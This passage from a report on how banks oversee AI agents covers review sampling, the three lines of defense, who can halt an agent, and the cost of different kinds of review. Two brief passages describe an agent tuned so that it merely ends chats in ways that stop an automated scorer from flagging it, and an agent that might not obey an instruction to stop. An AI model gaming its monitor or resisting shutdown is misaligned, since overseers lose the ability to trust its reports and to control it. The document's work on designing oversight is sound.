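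### Checking the conversations the scorer passed

The bank gets a firmer estimate if people read a random sample of both flagged and passed conversations each week. Suppose they read 200 of the 500 flagged conversations and find 83 faulty, then read 400 of the 9,500 passed ones and find one. Scaled up, that is about 207 faulty conversations among the flagged and 24 among the passed, or 2.3% of the total. The bank doesn't have to assume a sensitivity or specificity, but the reviewers do have to recognise the failures.

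The 95% range is then roughly 2% to 3.4%. If people instead read 600 conversations drawn at random from the whole week and found 14 failures, the estimate would be the same but the range would be wider, about 1.3% to 3.9%. When the scorer is used, most of the uncertainty comes from the single failure among the 400 passed conversations. The bank can narrow the range by combining several weeks of results, if neither the agent nor the scorer has changed. At five minutes each, the 600 reviews take 50 hours, a little more than one full-time job.

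As with refunds, reviewers should fill in the form before they see the machine's score. The bank should also calculate the results separately for each question. A scorer can be good at detecting requests for a person, because they appear in the transcript, but very poor at judging factual accuracy if it has no access to the customer's account. It may also share the agent's blind spots, as models from different companies did in Rupawalla's tests.

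The scorer also becomes less reliable if engineers use it as their target. If they revise the agent's instructions until the scorer flags fewer missed vulnerabilities, the agent may be recognising more of them, or it may only be ending each chat with a sympathetic sentence that stops the scorer from flagging it. Human reviewers can tell the difference from their own sample, provided the engineers don't tune the agent on those conversations as well.

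### How accurate are the scorers?

There is little public evidence on how accurately software scores bank conversations. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, software agreed with a human expert 88% of the time, but agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 230 of 10,000 conversations are faulty, a scorer that passes everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 97.7% of the time and finds none of the failures. A scorer with 88% agreement would disagree with that reviewer on 1,200 conversations. At most 230 of those could be missed failures, so at least 970 would be false alarms. The agents in the tests failed far more than 2.3% of the time, so a bank can't assume the 88% would carry over to its own chats.

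The FCA describes a small pilot in which a firm used an AI tool to predict where its communications might confuse or mislead different groups of customers. The firm reported a high average match when it tried the tool on a handful of communications that people had already tested, but the FCA gives no percentage. The communications covered stages such as advertising and opening an account rather than live conversations, so the pilot justifies little more than a larger test.

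The FCA also describes a chatbot at an unnamed firm. Customers had asked for a more direct way to raise queries, so the firm added a chat to its app that connected them with staff, and later used AI to send each query to the right team. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the average time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. The new chat channel, rather than the AI, may explain much of the gain.

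The chatbot also looks for keywords that may indicate vulnerability and passes those customers to a team that gives them priority. The FCA presents this as good practice but gives no figures on how many vulnerable customers the keywords miss. A keyword list will probably catch "bereavement" but miss a widow who writes that her husband always dealt with the bank. To estimate how many such customers are missed, the firm would need people to read a random sample of conversations where the chatbot found no keyword.

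## Who in the bank should carry out each check?

The people who review an agent's refunds and conversations could work in customer service, compliance or internal audit. Where they work affects how well they know the product, whose targets they must meet, and who checks their decisions. Large banks usually divide control work among three groups, known as the three lines of defense.

### The three lines of defense

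The first line is the business itself, such as the card-disputes department that uses a refund agent. Its work creates the risk, so it has to manage it. The second line is the risk and compliance departments, which set limits and check whether the business keeps to them. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board's audit committee.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, describes this division in its 2015 governance principles. The OCC (2023) guidelines for certain large US banks also give separate roles to front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors' own version, revised in 2020, lets an organisation combine business and risk roles but keeps internal audit independent of management.

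An AI agent's checks could fit into the three lines like this:

| Check | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a refund or release a batch | Business staff | They know the product, and their department answers for the result |
| Read a daily sample of finished cases | Business staff who did not approve them | They can correct a mistake quickly |
| Set the escalation triggers | The business proposes them; risk and compliance challenge them | A manager with a long queue has a reason to escalate too little |
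| Retest cases that business staff passed | Risk and compliance | The bank gets a catch rate that the business did not calculate for itself |
| Test whether the other checks work | Internal audit | Auditors take no part in running them |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) says a bank's board and senior management are responsible for "setting the overall approach and providing oversight", in a passage quoted by PYMNTS. The FSB's final guidance also asks firms to set approval triggers and, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), calls for clear roles and responsibilities. Directors won't read refund files, but they can decide how many wrong refunds the bank will tolerate and ask who is responsible for keeping within that limit.

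The owner of a refund agent should probably be the head of card disputes. The OCC's November framework suggests an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, permissions and monitoring, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The engineers who build the agent can explain why it failed, but they don't decide which refunds the bank should pay. If the bank buys the agent from a vendor, it is still accountable for how it uses the agent.

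### One missed refund

Suppose the agent pays the customer $200 for the duplicate hotel charge without noticing that the hotel has already refunded it. She now has $200 too much and has no reason to complain. The error might pass through the bank as follows:

1. On Monday, an employee in card disputes approves the credit. Her screen shows both charges but not the hotel's refund.
2. On Tuesday, a colleague reads 2% of Monday's finished cases. There is a 98% chance that this one isn't among them. If it is, he sees the same screen and probably passes it.
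3. Three weeks later, a compliance analyst retests a random sample of approved refunds. She searches the card account herself and finds the hotel's refund. She then discovers that the agent searches only from the date of the customer's message, so it misses any earlier refund.
4. The head of card disputes takes these claims away from the agent. Engineers correct the search and add merchants' refunds to the approval screen, and staff look for other customers whom the bank paid twice.
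5. Compliance checks a random sample of the customers whom staff left off that list.
6. At the next audit, an auditor asks why both of the department's checks missed the error and whether the correction still works. She also looks at other agents, and finds that the one for debit cards uses the same faulty search.

The fifth step matters because a department that has just admitted a mistake may want to close the matter quickly. The OCC's framework mentions independent verification that a bank has finished compensating customers after an AI error, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

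The Federal Reserve expects internal auditors to identify patterns of control problems across a firm, report them to senior management and the audit committee, and ensure that managers fix them. At the sixth step, the auditor therefore adds more by finding a pattern such as the faulty search in the debit card agent than by confirming again that the $200 was wrong. The analyst could not have seen this pattern because they tested only credit card refunds.

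### How compliance measures the business's catch rate

Planted errors are one way to measure how much reviewers catch. Compliance can also use real errors, by retesting cases that the reviewers approved.

In the earlier escalation example, reviewers at the invented bank read the 500 most suspicious refunds a day, of which 60 are wrong. Over 30 days they read 15,000. If they catch 80% of the errors and reject no correct refunds, they reject 1,440 refunds and approve 13,560. Of the approved refunds, 360 are wrong, but the bank doesn't know that number.

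Suppose compliance retests 600 of the approved refunds at random and finds 13 errors. If its analysts also catch 80% of the errors they see, then

estimated errors approved = (13 ÷ 600) × 13,560 ÷ 0.8 = 367

estimated catch rate = 1,440 ÷ (1,440 + 367) = 80%

The retests take 50 hours, and the 95% range for the catch rate runs from about 70% to 88%. This estimate is precise enough to reveal reviewers who approve nearly everything, but not to detect a small decline from one month to the next.

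Compliance should also retest some rejected refunds, because the calculation counts every rejection as a real error. Compliance can mix these refunds with approved ones and hide the original decisions. If the analysts recognise 40 of 50 refunds that were actually wrong, their own catch rate is 80%.

However, the errors that the business reviewers miss are usually harder to see than the ones they catch. If the analysts catch only 40% of the missed errors, they will find about six in the sample of 600 instead of 13. If they still assume they catch 80%, they will estimate the reviewers' catch rate at nearly 90%, when it is really 80%. Analysts who use the reviewers' screen are especially likely to make this mistake.

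### Three readings of one sample

Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 refunds are wrong. If business staff, compliance and internal audit all read the same 200 refunds, they would find an average of two errors, even if they caught every error in the sample. If each group read a different 200 and caught 80% of the errors in them, together they would find an average of almost five.

The bank may overestimate the strength of its evidence about the 200 because, as with a second approver, errors that look correct on a shared screen get past everyone who uses it. Three readings that each missed 20% of errors would together miss 0.8% (0.2<sup>3</sup>) only if they were independent.

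The three groups can also share a wrong rule, like the one Wells Fargo used to decide who owed a monthly fee. Similarly, if business staff and compliance both use the same AI scorer to choose which cases to review, neither group will look at the ones it passes.

Compliance has to reread some cases to measure the reviewers' catch rate, but should spend the rest of its time on cases nobody has read. Auditors can start from different records, such as customers' claims and the card's terms.

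### Should a compliance officer approve live actions?

The division is harder to maintain when an action raises a legal question. Suppose an agent proposes to refuse a loan and drafts a letter giving the reasons that Regulation B requires. A compliance officer may be the only person who can tell whether those reasons are specific enough. If she must approve the letter before the bank sends it, she can prevent a violation that a retest would discover weeks later.

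Approving live actions also gives her influence, because a manager can postpone acting on a recommendation in a monthly report but can't ignore someone who can block a loan decision. She also sees the agent's mistakes as they happen, which should help her set better triggers.

A compliance officer who approves some of an AI agent's actions has to judge her own decisions when she reports on whether approval works. She may miss the same problem again, and if she does notice it, she has to report her own mistake. Business staff may also check less carefully if they expect compliance to catch whatever they miss.

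Live approvals also take time away from retesting, because customers are waiting for them and the team does them first. Suppose a compliance team of four has 32 working hours a day. If it approves 300 actions at five minutes each, it has seven hours left, enough for 84 five-minute retests. On a day with 384 approvals, it has no time left. Nobody complains about a missing retest, so the team could go months without doing any.

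If the business department that benefits from the agent also approves its actions, that department answers for the agent's errors, and compliance stays free to criticise the approvals. However, the department's reviewers may know too little law, and their manager wants cases cleared quickly. The bank can reduce both problems by employing legal specialists in the department and letting reviewers send difficult cases to compliance for advice.

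The business should approve ordinary refunds, because the reviewer mostly has to establish what happened. Compliance has a good case for approving a small number of actions that depend on legal judgment, provided that someone outside the approving team retests them. A small bank with one compliance officer might pay an outside firm to do the retesting. Internal audit shouldn't approve any live actions, because nobody else in the bank is in a position to audit its work.

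### The US guidance of April 2026

US regulators now insist less on separate departments, at least for conventional models. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a wrong model or misuses a model. The new guidance is OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and Federal Reserve SR 26-2.

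The guidance retains "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who can get a model changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), these people need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to have an effect. A compliance officer who approves live actions gains standing but loses some independence. The 2011 version covered reporting lines and pay in detail, while the new one says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure".

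But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Orrick concludes that banks should use their broader risk management and governance practices to decide which controls these systems need. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

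The exclusion can leave parts of a refund system outside the guidance. A complex statistical score that estimates which refunds are likely to be wrong could count as a model, but the agent that proposes the refunds does not, and neither does a fixed rule that escalates everything above $1,000. A bank that applied its model-risk procedures only where the guidance applies would test the score but not the agent.

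The three agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not mention its publication. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' technology, in a document that mentions agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That request is not about model risk.

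In the meantime, the OCC's November framework partly fills the gap for its own examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. It gives four illustrative risk tiers, which Crowell & Moring reproduce. An autonomous payment agent is in the top tier, "critical", and reversible decision support that a person must approve is in the third, "moderate".

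A bank therefore has a reason to claim that people approve its agent's refunds, since approval makes the agent look less risky. Crowell & Moring warn that the bank may have to provide evidence of that oversight, and that reviewers' work shouldn't be reduced to "a nominal click". The catch rate from compliance's retests would be good evidence. If reviewers catch only 15% of errors, the bank should treat the agent much as it would treat one that acts alone.

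Auditors may also have more to do, because consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous uses of AI may warrant more frequent or deeper audits under the OCC's framework, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that some risk managers objected to a broader trend of US authorities substituting auditors for supervisors, warning that it could compromise the auditors' independence.

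### Who can stop the agent?

In October 2026, Reuters reported that the three US agencies were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, carried by Khaleej Times, 2026). PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that lawyers at Polsinelli advise banks to write down who can shut these systems down. Naming someone does little good if that person cannot be reached when a fault starts or needs a committee's permission to act.

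The National Law Review's summary of the OCC framework includes a reviewer's authority to reject, modify, pause or halt an action. A bank could divide that authority according to how much work the stop affects:

| Decision | Who should be able to make it |
|---|---|
| Reject one action | The employee reviewing it |
| Pause one type of action, such as refusing overseas claims | Any reviewer who finds a repeated error, or the manager on duty |
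| Stop the whole agent | The agent's owner, or the head of risk or compliance without the owner's consent |
| Restart it | The owner and compliance together, after a test of the repair |

Stopping the agent should need fewer people than restarting it, because a mistaken pause usually does much less harm than a late one. Suppose the date fault is causing 50 wrongful refusals a day, and each customer refused loses $200. If the bank waits a week for a committee to meet, another 350 customers lose a total of $70,000. If a reviewer pauses overseas claims for an hour because of a false alarm, about 21 customers wait a little longer.

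Risk and compliance need their own power to stop the agent because its owner may have promised savings that depend on it. If they can only advise a stop, the owner can keep the agent running during the dispute. Internal auditors should be able to demand a stop if they discover something urgent, but if they routinely stopped the agent themselves, they would be auditing a system they help run.

An agent may not follow an instruction to stop, so software outside the agent should withdraw its access to the payment system. The bank should rehearse this and measure the time between the decision to stop and the agent's last action. After a stop, staff have to deal with half-finished cases. If the agent has posted the $200 but not sent the letter, staff must finish the case by hand. If a refund has been approved but not paid, they must check it again before releasing it, because the fault that led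 to the stop may have affected it.

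## What does each kind of review cost, and which work does it suit?

When an employee reviews an AI agent's work, the bank pays for her time. If the customer has to wait, that costs the customer something too, and somebody bears the loss from each mistake that gets through. A bank can compare the four kinds of review by adding these up:

total cost = reviewers' time + customers' delay + losses that remain

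### How much of an agent's cost is human review?

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Where AI agents pay off*, by the consulting firm McKinsey. When an agent does a customer service task in banking, human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs. Tokens, the small pieces of text that model suppliers charge for, frequently account for only 20 to 25%.

McKinsey attributes its findings to "our experience" and "our analysis". It doesn't say how many banks or agents the percentage covers, what the reviewers checked or how long they took. The percentage excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey repeated the percentage in an October 2026 paper on financial crime, whose productivity results come mainly from McKinsey's own projects at European banks, according to CafeF's *Nhận biết khách hàng và phòng chống rửa tiền*.

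Oversight's share of the variable cost depends heavily on how many cases the bank decides to review. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. Suppose a bank reviews 15% of its agent's runs at $4 each, an average of 60 cents a run. If oversight is then about 72% of the variable cost, tokens cost roughly 19 cents a run. Oversight would be about 95% of the cost if the bank reviewed every run, and about 30% if it reviewed 2%. A high percentage therefore doesn't show that the bank reviews too much.

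In the October paper, McKinsey said that banks could cut these costs by more than half, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. Sampling outputs instead of checking every one is only one of the measures. Others include using cheaper models for simple tasks and reducing duplicated work. McKinsey also cautioned that in regulated work, checking less often is a compliance decision as well as a technical one. The savings on reviewers don't account for the extra errors that reach customers.

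Machine checks cost money too. McKinsey estimates that 30 to 50% of the agents in a network may need to work on quality assurance and traceability, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. Bautzer reports in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* that spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs. If tokens become a larger expense, the human share of costs will fall even if reviewers do as much work as before.

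### How long does a review take?

The best comparison for a refund check comes from US food benefits. States that make too many payment errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) will soon have to pay part of the benefits, so some have experienced staff check cases before benefits are paid. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that in one state, checking income alone took under five minutes and a broader check took about seven and a half. At the study's labour cost of $40 an hour, the short check cost under $3.33 and the longer one about $5. The invented bank's $4 for a refund is therefore reasonable, but a loan file would take much longer to check.

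Chohlas-Wood used past cases to simulate three ways of choosing what to check. A risk score ranks cases but doesn't show the reviewer where the error might be. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a pay slip. The third method combines the two. Error rates were high enough to trigger the new charges in 26 states and Washington, D.C. The combined method brought 26 of these 27 below the limit, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

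Part of that advantage comes from the study's assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. The combined method remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures, but nobody has yet shown that AI can find SNAP errors this reliably. Flags also miss income that an applicant never mentioned. A bank can still apply the idea cheaply by having each flag name the suspected error, such as "this charge already has a credit", because a reviewer who sees only "risk score 84" has to search the whole file.

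According to U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?*, some states have found that checks before payment delay people's benefits, and they now check and correct cases within 30 days after the decision. *Is This Working?* suggests judging a review by the number of errors staff fix per hour. At the invented bank, reviewers who read every refund stop about one error every ten hours. Reviewers who read a random sample find errors at the same rate, while those who read the most suspicious 5% of refunds stop more than one an hour.

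### The cost of reviewing 10,000 refunds

Reviewing all 10,000 refunds before approval would take the invented bank 833 hours a day, or about 119 people reading for seven hours each. This would cost $40,000 a day and prevent $16,000 of losses. If the bank instead escalates only 5% of refunds to reviewers, and these include 60 of the 100 errors, review would cost $2,000 a day and prevent $9,600 of losses.

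For batch sign-off, suppose the bank releases the refunds in 20 batches of 500, and a supervisor reads 20 from each batch and corrects only the errors she finds. Suppose also that holding a refund costs the customer $2. The last column shows the result if each error loses $5,000 that the bank can't recover.

| Arrangement | Reviewers' time | Customers' delay | Losses that remain at $200 an error | Total at $200 an error | Total at $5,000 an error |
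|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Blocking approval of everything | $40,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $64,000 | $160,000 |
| Escalation of 5% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $10,400 | $13,400 | $263,000 |
| Batch sign-off, reading 4% | $1,600 | $20,000 | $19,360 | $40,960 | $505,600 |
| Sampling of 2% | $800 | $0 | $19,680 | $20,480 | $500,800 |

For $200 refunds, escalation is the only arrangement that costs less than having no review. Requiring approval for every refund costs more than three times as much as having no review, and the table understates that cost because it leaves out the correct refunds that reviewers reject. If reviewers rejected 99 correct refunds a day, as in the earlier example, customers would lose $19,800 a day, which is more than approval saves.

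For $5,000 payments that the bank can't recover, however, requiring approval for each one prevents $400,000 of losses a day and is the cheapest arrangement. Sampling still finds 1.6 errors, but too late to get any money back.

The table also leaves out the main reason to sample, which is to find systematic errors. The date fault costs customers $10,000 a day, and escalation alone would miss it because it sets off no trigger. If the bank also reads 200 of the refunds it didn't escalate, its total cost rises from $13,400 to about $14,100 a day, but it finds the fault after an average of about 60 wrongful refusals, or $12,000 of losses. If it waited for complaints, it would wrongly refuse about 700 customers and cost them $140,000. The sample therefore pays for itself if a fault like this starts about twice a year. The saving is smaller if the bank eventually finds and repays everyone.

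### When does the cheapest arrangement change?

For losses between $200 and $5,000, a bank can review only the riskiest part of the work. Using the risk scores from the earlier escalation example and counting the $2 delay, reviewing the riskiest 5% is cheapest for losses from $100 to about $560. Reviewing the riskiest 20% is cheapest from there to $3,000, and reviewing everything is cheapest above that.

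These limits assume that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. If they catch only 40% and each error costs $5,000, requiring approval for everything costs $360,000 a day, slightly more than the $352,000 for reviewing the riskiest 20%.

The comparison also shouldn't assume the same catch rate for both arrangements, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. One in 25 of the riskiest 2,000 refunds is wrong, compared with one in 100 overall. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in the smaller group but less than about 74% when they read every refund, requiring approval for every refund is no longer the cheapest option, even at $5,000. A bank should therefore measure the catch rate under the workload it plans to give its reviewers.

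Faster reviews can create more work than they save. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer that trusted the drafter too much spent 21 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the defects it missed led to 135 minutes of later work. The reviewer was an AI model and the researchers had set the times, so the numbers don't apply to bank staff. But a manager who records only the minutes saved would also overlook the later work.

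How well the trigger picks out errors matters as much as the catch rate. At $200 an error, escalating 5% of refunds is worthwhile only if those refunds include at least 19 of the 100 errors. That may be hard when the agent is confident in its errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should check. When people could check 20% of the answers, methods that relied on the model's output caught 7 to 25% of the confident errors, while a random choice would catch about 20%. Methods that read the model's internal state caught 26 to 40%, but a bank that rents its model over the internet usually can't see that state.

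*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports similar reversals for an environmental AI system. Sending doubtful cases to people cost slightly more than full automation when a missed case cost 5 units, but 78% less when a missed case cost 100. When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, escalating fewer cases worked best, but the results were still poor.

All these sums treat each error as separate, which is reasonable for refunds to different customers. It is less reasonable when an agent builds on its own earlier work, as it might in a loan file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of this. If a review costs *r*, an unreviewed action causes an average harm of *h*, and β measures how far unreviewed errors spread, then the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

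(*r* − *h*) ÷ (2 × β × *h*)

when the result is between 0 and 1. In the paper's examples, people review about a fifth of actions when the average harm is a third of the cost of a review, and nearly all of them when it is 80%. If the harm exceeds the cost, they review everything. For the invented bank's refunds, the average harm is $2 and a review costs $4, so these examples would suggest reviewing far more than 5%. But one customer's wrong refund rarely causes another's, so β is close to zero and the model gives little reason to review ordinary refunds. The paper presents the model as a concept and doesn't estimate β from real agents.

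### The four kinds compared

The next table uses the same 10,000 refunds. The time to find the date fault is the average wait until a reviewer recognises one faulty case.

| | Isolated errors caught, out of 100 | Time to find the date fault | Reviewing cost a day | Customer delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval of everything | 80 | About 36 minutes, plus the queue | $40,000 | Everyone waits for a reviewer | Reviewers click through, or their screen lacks the record that matters |
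| Exception-only escalation of 5% | 48 | Never, if it sets off no trigger | $2,000 | One customer in 20 waits | The agent is confidently wrong and nobody sees the case |
| Batch sign-off, reading 4% | 3.2 | 15 hours | $1,600 | Everyone waits a little over two hours on average | The total is right but single payments are wrong |
| Post-execution sampling of 2% | 1.6, after they take effect | 30 hours | $800 | None | The money has gone, or the reviews pile up unread |

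Batch sign-off suits refunds poorly because the supervisor reads only a random sample of them, but everyone has to wait. It is better suited to work that already goes out together, such as a payroll file, because batching adds little delay and software can check the totals at almost no cost.

### Rare disasters and harms without a price

An agent's average loss can be small even when a single loss could ruin the bank. Suppose a payments agent has a one in 10,000 chance each day of causing a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a day, which a large bank could afford, but a bank with $300 million of capital would fail the first time the loss occurred.

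The bank also doesn't know that the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000. After ten years without one, it could say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about one in 1,200 a day, so the expected loss could be more than $400,000 a day. This is a strong reason not to rely on expected losses alone for large payments.

Reviewing every action protects poorly against enormous errors, because approvers can miss them, as they did in Citigroup's Revlon payment. A limit enforced by software works better. If the software blocks the agent from sending more than $2 million a day, and the agent can't change that limit, a mistake by the agent can't cost $500 million. Once the bank has capped the worst loss, it can use expected costs to decide how many of the remaining actions people should check.

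Other harms are hard to price. A customer who can't pay her rent without a $200 refund loses far more than $200. The total is also the same whether the 100 errors fall on customers at random or all fall on people whose foreign documents the agent misreads, though the second is much worse and may be illegal discrimination. A bank should therefore set separate limits on these harms, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups of customers, and not let savings elsewhere justify exceeding them.

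More review doesn't always protect customers. The nonprofit Code for America warns that checking every SNAP case before payment isn't feasible or sustainable, and its *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises states to watch for backlogs, late decisions and more refusals on procedural grounds. A bank that adds an approval step should watch for the same effects, since an unsure reviewer can protect herself by asking the customer for another document.

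### Choosing a combination

In The Business Times, Wei You Pan lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as factors in deciding what people should check. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds whether a person can still intervene. If the money has gone, checking a case may be a poor use of a reviewer's time even when it is very likely to contain an error. These factors lead to different combinations of review for refunds, large payments, loan refusals and conversations.

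For refunds of about $200, the bank should use software to enforce a limit on each claim, escalate the riskiest 5% and post the rest at once. People then review a random sample of the refunds that weren't escalated. This costs the invented bank about $14,100 a day in total. The bank should treat refusals the same way before it sends the letter, and include the customer's loss in the score.

Large external payments should require blocking approval, because the bank may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Suppose the agent misdirects one transfer in 100,000. A $4 review that catches 80% of these errors would prevent an average loss of $8 on each $1 million transfer, so it would be worth its cost on transfers above $500,000. A second $4 review could catch only the errors the first missed, so even if the two were fully independent, it would be worth its cost only above $2.5 million.

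The second approver should work from the invoice or the customer's original instruction, without seeing the agent's proposal. Software should check the payee and cap the daily total. People have to approve an instant payment before the customer authorises it. The bank can still sample completed transfers to check whether approvers read the evidence.

Customers may want a limit too. Bautzer reports that in a McKinsey survey of retail banking customers, 72% of those who use AI said they would let a banking agent do one financial task, but would cap autonomous approvals at $500. Survey answers are weak evidence of what customers would accept, and a bank should still set its limit by the losses it could prevent.

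Someone with the authority to change a loan refusal should read the file before the letter goes out. The applicant has more to lose than the bank, and the legal deadline usually leaves time for a careful review. Regulators are also more conservative about credit decisions than about call centres, according to a speaker on McKinsey's podcast.

Suppose the bank refuses 200 applications a day, 2% of them wrongly, and each review takes half an hour and costs $24. If reviewers check every refusal and catch 80% of the errors, they would prevent 3.2 wrongful refusals a day at $1,500 each. That seems cheap compared with the roughly $24,000 per account that Wells Fargo paid for errors in mortgage modifications and related work, although an ordinary loan refusal will usually do less harm. Reviewers can't correct a wrong lending rule that they follow themselves, so the bank should also recalculate every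 decision independently from the official rule. It should sample approvals too, because an applicant who gets a loan she can't repay is unlikely to complain at first.

Approving every reply in a live conversation is slow and expensive. At the invented bank's rates, reviewing 10,000 conversations a week with seven replies each would take 583 hours and cost $28,000. Software can check each reply and hold only the few that decide a complaint or recommend a product. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes an automated audit of an AI agent's actions that typically took 0.43 seconds and cost $0.0028 an action. At that price, checking all 70,000 replies would cost about $200 a week. The audit ran on past actions, so a bank would have to test whether such a check can hold replies in its own live chats.

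People should then read a sample of the conversations, including some from each customer group the bank most wants to protect. Reading 600 a week costs $2,400, which brings the total to about $2,600, less than a tenth of the cost of approving every reply. The remaining risk is that a customer acts on a wrong answer before anyone reads it. If a wrong answer could lead her to miss a deadline or move her savings, the agent should use text an employee has already approved or pass her to a person.
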